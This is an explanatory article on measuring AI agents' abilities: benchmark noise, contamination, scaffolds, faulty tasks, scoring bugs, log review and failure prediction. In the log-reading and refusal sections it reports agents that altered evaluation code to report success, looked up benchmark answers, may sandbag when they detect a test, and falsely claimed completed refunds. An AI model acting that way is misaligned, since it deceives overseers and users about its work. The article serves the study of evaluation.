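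Real agents fall between the two examples. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral 2 five times on each task and found an average success rate of 63.5%. It solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five runs (pass^5) and 76.2% in at least one (pass@5). With a 63.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 10% in all five runs and more than 99% in at least one. So it must almost always solve many tasks and almost never solve many others, with a group in between where the result depends on luck. DeepSWE-preview, in the other scaffold, was less consistent. It averaged 34.4% but solved only 15.5% of the tasks in all five runs.

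Newer models have the same problem. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got everything right at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, but all three times on only 31%. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on the tasks labelled "stop". It solved each of them either all three times or not at all, which doesn't by itself mean that it solved many.

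### How much of a benchmark score is luck

An agent that scores 70% on 500 tasks would probably score between 66% and 74% over a very large number of similar tasks, because the sampling error is about 2 percentage points. If two agents each take their own random set of 500 tasks, the error in the difference between their scores is about 2.9 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation only when the gap is nearly 6 points or more. When both agents take the same tasks, as they do on a benchmark, a smaller gap can be enough to make luck unlikely, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores.

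Part of this error comes from the choice of tasks in the benchmark and part from random variation between runs. Repeating the benchmark reveals only the second part. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 set-ups, each a combination of a model, a scaffold and a temperature. They ran each set-up ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Across set-ups, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which is how far scores typically lie from their average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The spread was no smaller at a temperature of 0.

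They then calculated how many runs of the whole benchmark it would take to detect a real improvement in each agent. The table allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the improvement.

| Real improvement | Runs per agent, low spread (0.7 points) | Runs per agent, median spread (1.5 points) | Runs per agent, high spread (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
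| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most papers report a single run. With the median spread of 1.5 points, two single-run scores have to differ by about 4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.5) before one can be reasonably confident that the agents differ even on these particular tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be due only to a lucky run. The models they tested were well below the best available in 2026, and a stronger agent that solves most tasks every time should have a smaller spread, but this would have to be measured.

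Some benchmarks now build in repetition. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 20 runs for each of 507 business tasks, or 10,140 runs per agent. Repetition also helps find the tasks on which an agent is inconsistent, which an average can hide. In *AgentLens* (2026), five repeats of a benchmark with the model GLM-5.1 gave an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and got mixed results on the other 16.

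Repeating a benchmark doesn't remove the chance variation that comes from which tasks were chosen. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest would get the same score every time it repeated a 500-task benchmark, but its score would typically move by 1.3 points on a new set of 500 similar tasks.

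## How are an agent's abilities found and measured?

To measure what an agent can do, an evaluator chooses tasks, builds an environment for them, picks a scaffold and a budget, runs the agent and scores its output. Careful evaluators also read the logs. Each step affects the score, some by tens of percentage points, so a benchmark result reflects the whole set-up and not just the model.

### Choosing the tasks

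A test measures ability best when its tasks were not in the model's training data. If the training data included the tasks or their solutions, a problem called contamination, the model may pass by reproducing a memorized answer. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to contamination because its tasks come from public GitHub repositories that also contain the original fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests require an option called "edit_only", which isn't requested in the bug report. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this option around version 4.1. The same model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It is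 unclear how much contamination raised the overall scores, since a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out. A tester could search a conventional program's code for stored answers.

Benchmarks also stop being useful once they are saturated, which means several models score so close to 100% that the scores no longer show which is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. New benchmarks don't stay hard for long either. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks, scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

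How a model solves easy tasks may still help predict its performance on harder ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used a judge model to compare pairs of transcripts of correctly solved tasks, and predicted the models' ability on harder tasks from its verdicts. The squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a weak baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of models from the previous six months. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It may therefore fail when a new kind of model appears, which is when a good estimate would be most useful.

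### Building the environment

The environment is the computer system in which the agent works, including the files, programs and data that a task needs. If something is missing, even a perfect agent can fail. *Veritas* (2026) reports that when its researchers ran the official solutions to the 70 tasks of a benchmark called TB-Science in their own environment, the solutions earned full marks on only 40. Without this check, the researchers might have blamed an agent for losing marks on the other 30. For similar reasons, the research organisation Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are those it has validated on its own machines (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

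Small gaps in the test setup can considerably lower an agent's measured performance. The research group Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*).

A test environment can also contain the solution to a task. Some agents working on SWE-bench found a later version of the code, with the fix already in it, in the project's stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding models copying solutions this way.

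### Choosing a scaffold and a budget

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple scaffold. The scaffold gave the agent a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The agent solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

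The best scaffolds typically gave the model more computation or more freedom to act. They often also built in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Anyone who saw only the first result would have underestimated, by almost half, the performance people could already get from the model.

Telling which part of a scaffold helps is harder, because adding instructions also makes the prompt longer. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) separated the two effects in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, using the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench. Some agents received a prewritten plan for the task, and others received an equal number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. Agents with a plan succeeded 7 percentage points more often (90% interval: 1 to 13 points). Most of the gain came on complex tasks, and one model, Kimi,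 hardly benefited.

An agent's measured abilities also depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which each tenfold increase in tokens, up to 50 million, raised agents' performance by roughly the same amount. An evaluator who stopped those agents after 2 million tokens would have missed part of what they could do.

### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

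ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them, and an agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

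The scaffolds differ in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it becomes too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest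 in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

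In the Standard harness, the effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points, and low effort scored lower than none. In the Provider Adapter, the setting changed the score by about 3 points. Adding a fixed number of points therefore can't convert a score from one scaffold to the other. The better result also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different models in different harnesses. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

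Astra's 99.9% score is the better estimate of what it can do in these games. Its 62.7% score is better for comparing it with other models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) similarly runs every model on its public dashboard in one plain scaffold that has only a command line, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

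But a shared scaffold isn't entirely neutral. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers increasingly train their models to work with their own scaffolds, so a model may do worse in a generic one. A scaffold's limits can also affect some models more than others. The log-analysis project *Taxi* (2026) compared four agents that used the same tools to review warnings about possible security flaws in code. File-size limits caused 38–39% of the two Gemini models' tool failures, whereas Claude's were mostly searches that found nothing.

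### Refusals and models that recognise a test

The evaluator then runs the agent, preferably several times because the results vary. Some runs fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. Kirgis and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute found it had underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because some of them refused the task. Other models stopped working on it without openly refusing. The scoring program counted both as failures.

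A model may also detect that it is being tested. Test tasks often look artificial, and models' written reasoning sometimes mentions this. A model that detects a test could behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse (sandbagging). A good score is then weaker evidence of how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a bad score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability. Reading the model's reasoning can help show whether it detected the test, but a model may do so without mentioning it.

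### Scoring the results

Many benchmarks contain tasks with wrong answer keys or unfair tests. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench because an earlier review by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Kirgis and colleagues checked the same 50 tasks and found faults in 25. In some, the answer key required the agent to cancel a booking against the airline's written policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which suggests that careful reviewers can't always decide whether a task is fair.

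When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents averaged only 1.6% on the removed tasks. Faulty tasks can distort other measurements too. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence matched their results better on the clean tasks, because an agent that correctly reports success looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

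The review of tau-bench looked for failed runs that should have passed, but faults in a benchmark can also raise scores. In some airline tasks, the right response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks. Because it does the same thing every time, its pass^5 is also 38%, well above the 20.8% that real agents averaged on the full set.

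OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks, and three experts reviewed each candidate. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description didn't mention. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

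The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95. Flawed tests could therefore account for most of its failures, but the audit doesn't show how many of the 82 problems that model failed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026, after another audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Automated review found 200 broken tasks and human reviewers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that an unfinished repair could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes might come from lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory, and readers can't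 tell which from the score alone.

The scoring program may itself have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one after running 4,320 conversations on tau-bench. Tau-bench's scoring function works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the official solution. It returns the right score but leaves the official solution's database in place. Chen's own software then scored each conversation again, so it compared the official solution with itself. Correcting this reduced the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. The bug didn't affect tau-bench's own software, which uses the first score.

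Chen recommends testing the scoring program on simple cases with known answers. The official solution and an answer with an acceptable alternative spelling should pass, and an agent that accomplishes nothing should fail. These ordinary software tests work because the scoring program is ordinary software, even when the agent it scores is not.

### Reading the logs

A log records what the agent received, what it wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need logs because a pass or a fail doesn't show how the agent reached that result. Their examples include agents that searched the web for a benchmark's answers and agents that altered the evaluation code to report success. METR, which measures the length of tasks agents can complete, documented the altered code. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.7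 Sonnet found the answer in the benchmark's own dataset online and acknowledged that the dataset existed to test AI agents.

Logs can also show differences between agents with similar scores. On tau-bench's airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5. But in conversations where the customer pressed for an exception to the rules, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to give in.

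The four agents in *Taxi* produced 10,515 runs with more than 87,000 steps, too many for anyone to read. Simple searches still revealed that all four agents misjudged the same 574 warnings, whereas independent errors would have produced only about 120 such cases. Almost half of the 574 came from a single software project. Shared errors like these could mean that the models have a common weakness or that the answer key is wrong, but they give a reviewer specific cases to check.

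Evaluators often have another language model read the logs, but its judgements need checking too. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the faulty tasks in tau-bench, it caught 23 of the 25 they had found by hand but also flagged 12 others. That is good enough to narrow the search, but not to replace human reviewers. The researchers acknowledge that the money spent on reading logs could pay for more runs or more tasks, but they argue that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely. This seems right when the scoring may be faulty, because more runs would only be scored with the same error.

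### Finding abilities that nobody tested for

Benchmarks measure abilities that someone already had in mind, so people have to explore to find a model's other abilities. A conventional program can also surprise its owner, but its code and manual at least provide a list of functions to start from.

Before releasing a model, developers often invite specialists, such as chemists or security researchers, to look for abilities the developers hadn't expected. These experts can follow up on anything odd, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. Changing the set-up can help them. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a scaffold that let it run its own code, it wrote new software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. These games can be played with moves alone, and tests in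 the ordinary scaffold would not have revealed this ability.

Researchers can also use one model to explore what another can do. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much the replies revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the exact fix. This method can try far more questions than a team of people could. However, GPT-5 had a specific target and the correct answers to compare with the replies. Automating a search for abilities that nobody has thought of is much harder, because the search needs some way to recognise them.

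Logs from ordinary tests can also reveal unexpected abilities. In the ARC-AGI-3 logs, ARC Prize noticed that Astra had invented a compact notation for the games, which used a few symbols to record the positions of objects and plan sequences of moves. The score measured only how efficiently Astra played, so finding the notation required reading its notes.

Users find more abilities after release because they try far more things than any developer could, often with their own scaffolds. OpenAI lists several games that outsiders showed GPT-5.6 Sol playing successfully, including Pokémon FireRed and a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. These successes made the model's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 look odd, and OpenAI cites them as a reason it examined the harness. Such demonstrations are imperfect evidence because people are more likely to share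 successes than failures and may not say how many attempts they made, but one genuine success is enough to show that an ability exists.

### What would show that an ability is absent?

A failure is much weaker evidence about an agent's abilities than a success. If an agent fails a task in all of 64 independent runs, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the model, scaffold, budget and environment used in those runs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game when its reasoning was preserved, although no leading model had previously got past the first level. Any number of failures on the later levels in the official harness would not have shown that it was unable to solve them.

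Before concluding that an agent lacks an ability, an evaluator has to show that the task can be completed. The official solution should pass in the same environment, and it helps if a person can complete the task with the same tools. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, used both checks. It replayed the official solutions and corrected 101 of its 580 tasks after a manual review. A person then took the agent's place and completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every attempt, so neither missing information nor a broken tool can explain the failures on those tasks.

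The evaluator then has to try seriously to elicit the ability, by testing several scaffolds, including the one the developer recommends, and raising the budget until the score stops improving. Further training on similar tasks is a stronger test, because it can bring out an ability that prompts fail to reach. The logs should show that the agent attempted the task and got the substance wrong, rather than refusing, running out of time or struggling with a file format. If skilled, motivated people have tried all this and failed, it is reasonable to believe that the agent lacks the ability for now.

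A finding that an agent lacks an ability means only that testers could not elicit it with a certain amount of effort. A better scaffold may overturn that finding next month without any change to the model. A programmer could settle the question for a small conventional program by reading its code, but nobody can yet do that with a model's parameters.

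## Can one tell which tasks an agent will complete, and which run will fail?

One can predict fairly well which tasks an agent will complete, even before it starts. Predicting which of several runs of the same task will fail is much harder, especially early in a run. The agent's own confidence helps predict the outcome only near the end, and in many failed runs the agent still ends by reporting that the job is done.

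### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, a method from the design of exams, treats each agent as a test-taker and each task as an exam question. In its simplest version, an agent has one number for its ability, θ, and a task has one for its difficulty, β. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 1, an 88% chance if the difficulty is −1, and a 12% chance if it is 3. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by fitting the formula to a table of which agents solved which tasks.

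This method only works for tasks that some agents have already attempted. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extended it to new coding tasks. A language model graded each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and another model converted the task's text into a list of numbers. A linear formula fitted to tasks of known difficulty then estimated the difficulty of new ones.

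On SWE-bench Verified tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions reached an AUROC of 0.841. The right comparison is 0.718, which one could reach by knowing only each agent's average success rate. That baseline is better than guessing because the results mix strong and weak agents.

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | With predicted difficulty | With difficulty fitted to the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
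| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The last column uses the very results it predicts, so it shows the most that this kind of formula could achieve.

The 0.841 also depends on the official solution and the tests, which a buyer wouldn't have. With the problem description alone, the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.74. A buyer wondering whether an agent can handle her old billing system is probably closer to this last case.

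Ge and colleagues also treated an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. This let them predict results for untested combinations, as long as both parts appeared in other agents. On SWE-bench Verified, these predictions scored 0.930, against 0.852 for predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task. They warn that adding the two numbers may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

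Such predictions can also make testing cheaper. A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs roughly $350 to $500. The researchers started with an agent's predicted ability, then chose tasks it had close to a 50% chance of completing, because those results are the most informative about its ability. The starting estimate alone was as accurate as testing the agent on about 10 random tasks, but the advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

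### Which abilities a task needs

A single difficulty number can't explain why an agent would fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social sciences and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

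A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half of the questions right. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2.

A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 kinds of task, and the researchers tested 15 models on them. A classifier given only these ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.84. This fell to 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The researchers calculated the AUROC for each model separately, so predicting from a model's average score alone would give 0.5. In that respect, the result is more impressive than the similar figure for coding agents. But the questions are also much more varied, and it is easier to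 rank questions that differ widely in difficulty.

Most of the questions need a single answer and no interaction, so the same accuracy may not carry over to agents. One of the scales, which measures how much work a question contains, does suggest why long tasks are hard. Ten simple additions in one question need no more mathematical skill than one addition, but they give the model ten chances to make a mistake.

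### What people expect

People who give work to an agent usually have no such ratings and go by intuition. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to whether it will answer another correctly. People generalised in consistent ways, but their expectations often didn't match the models' strengths. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

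*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* the same year, compared several generations of models. The models did better on questions that people found easier, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. Newer models also gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question, and people checking the answers often missed the errors. Both studies used single questions and models from 2023 or earlier, so they are dated and provide little evidence of how well people can judge today's agents.

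### Hard tasks and failed runs

An estimate of a task's difficulty gives every run at that task the same chance of success. Deciding whether to stop a run under way requires knowing whether it is going worse than other runs at the same task. Developers have built monitors that read a run's log as it grows and estimate the risk of failure. The developers often report AUROC values between 0.85 and 0.94 for these monitors.

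Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues at North Carolina State University argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) that such figures may come largely from recognising hard tasks. In their example, the same agent attempted two tasks from the Django library ten times each, solving one nine times and the other only once.

Suppose a predictor uses only the task, giving every run at the easier task a 10% risk of failure and every run at the harder task a 90% risk. The 20 runs include 10 failures and 10 successes, which form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the reverse is true and it ranks them incorrectly. The other 18 pairs are ties because both runs come from the same task. Counting ties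 as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.900. Within either task, it is 0.500, the same as guessing.

With more tasks, pairs from the same task become much rarer. The AUROC for all runs together, or pooled AUROC, is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC across tasks),

where *w* is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. In the researchers' data, *w* was at most 0.00068. If a monitor went from guessing to perfection within tasks, its pooled AUROC would therefore rise by only about 0.0003.

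### What a monitor can tell early in a run

The researchers used four collections, totaling about 164,000 runs, in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In 22% to 41% of model-task combinations, at least one run succeeded and at least one failed. These cases test whether a monitor can tell successful runs from failed ones when the task and the model stay the same.

| Runs | What the predictor used | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
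|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama 3 models, coding | The model's failure rate at the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Three Llama 3 models, coding | First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Three Llama 3 models, coding | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Three Llama 3 models, coding | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, coding | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| 17 models, ten domains | The current run | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

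The predictor with the best pooled score used no information from the run it was rating. Monitors that other teams had built did no better at telling successful runs from failed runs of the same task. One of them, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when only the task was available to judge. After one step, its AUROC among runs of the same task was between 0.49 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

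Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity gives a warning of failure that its text doesn't. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of two open models during a run. Among runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. For one model, the data ruled out an early signal with an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not a weaker one.

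Some monitors also look better than they are because their developers test them a quarter of the way through each run, a point that can't be identified until the run has ended. When the researchers rebuilt a monitor called Automata, it reached an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% point but only 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run.

Failures become easier to recognise as a run goes on. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Weaker models' failures were also easier to predict. Across the 17 models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that greater ability makes failures less predictable, but it is a reason not to expect results from weak agents to hold for strong ones.

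To test how useful these predictions are, the researchers replayed recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens. An agent that took the tasks in turn solved 53 of 500, while one that prioritised tasks with a high estimated chance of success relative to the tokens they needed solved 162. The comparison is somewhat generous to the second agent, because it assumed that each task's average token use was known. Adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs after five turns made no clear difference, though the average result was slightly worse.

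The researchers then simulated better monitors. Stopping runs early began to help only when the AUROC within tasks reached 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, or 0.84 with 10 million. The early monitors they had tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The requirement is high partly because a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded, and probably also because an agent that already favours tasks it can solve has fewer failures to catch. The thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget, and nobody tested them on live agents.

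### Comparing a run with earlier runs at the same task

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) had much more success in *Divergent Paths*, where they distinguished successful from failed runs at the same task with an AUROC of up to 0.95. They ran three models 50 times on each task in three benchmarks covering customer service (τ²-bench), calling software functions and medical diagnosis. They kept only tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the result couldn't come from recognising hard tasks.

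The method turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A model named Precog-RM then compares a new run with earlier runs at the same task whose outcomes are known, and checks whether the new run is more like the successes or the failures. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.95 on τ²-bench, depending on the agent's model, and between 0.78 and 0.87 on the medical tasks.

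Timing explains part of the difference between the two studies, because the 0.95 comes from complete runs. In τ²-bench, the log of a complete run contains every change the agent made to the database, and those changes largely determine the score. Comparing that log with earlier successes is therefore closer to grading a finished run than to predicting its result. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because even with complete runs, the North Carolina State team's predictors reached only about 0.66 within tasks on one coding collection, and EarlyEval stayed below 0.58 on another.

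The accuracy of these predictions probably depends heavily on the examples available. In the main test, Precog-RM could compare each run with about 33 labelled runs at the same task, whereas the North Carolina State team tested its monitors on unseen tasks. Gill and colleagues found that their method needed only two successes and two failures to match simpler methods that had eight of each. The kind of task may matter too, since Gill and colleagues did not use a software repair benchmark. Two good repairs can involve quite different searches and edits, while two correct refunds usually need the same database changes. No experiment has yet varied the examples and the kind of task separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

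The model's strength doesn't seem to explain the gap. On τ²-bench, the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, had the most predictable runs, but its results on the function-calling benchmark were among the least predictable.

Gill and colleagues also made predictions during runs, using a version of their predictor that could make no prediction when its confidence was too low. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of τ²-bench runs early and was correct for 84% of those runs, which saved a fifth of all steps. On the medical tasks, its early predictions were about as accurate as guessing. These accuracies combine different tasks, so they may again partly reflect differences in difficulty.

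Early stopping is most practical in training, where a developer runs a model many times on each task and learns the results anyway. In one test, it cut the computation for training a small customer-service agent by 47%. The agent's success rate after training was 31.9%, compared with 35.0% without early stopping and 20.8% before training. A shop that handles thousands of similar refunds could also collect enough runs with known results, but someone who asks an agent to fix a new bug once has no earlier runs to compare with.

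### An agent's confidence before, during and after a run

One can also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, state its confidence with every action in text-based games. In a check on 64 tasks, its stated confidence at the first step was 50% every time.

Hathidara then trained the model with a reward for accurate confidence. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

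1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

A model that states a confidence of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96 if the agent succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. The model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of success. In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, the AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 with training that included this kind of reward.

The improvement came from the model recognising which tasks it would fail. Its confidence at the first step was still no better than guessing at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed. In another game, TextWorld, training helped to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task in the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the whole game. Confidence also came much closer to the actual success rate, though Hathidara notes that much of this came from the model learning that it usually fails.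 Training can therefore improve a small model's forecasts, but we can't tell from these results how well the best models can forecast their own success.

Larger models give useful confidence ratings once they have finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research difficult questions online and state their confidence after every step. The final rating predicted whether the answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure they tried averaged above 0.60, including stated confidence and token probabilities. Even 90% of the way through, every average was below 0.70.

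These figures also combine different questions, so some of the 0.85 must come from recognising which questions are hard. The halfway point is known only once the run has ended, which if anything should make the early ratings look better than they would in practice.

The researchers attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average run had 8.5. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches, but those ratings were about searches it later abandoned. Its confidence rose to 95% after it found the right man, Francis L. Bartels.

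Li and colleagues found that it worked better to let the agent finish, then restart it if its final confidence was low, than to interrupt it midway. This fits the North Carolina State results, although the tasks were quite different.

### False claims of success

Most agents don't give a numerical estimate of their confidence unless asked. They report what they have done, and the report may be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench conversations by agents from eight model families. One kind of failure is a false report of success, such as an agent telling a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either.

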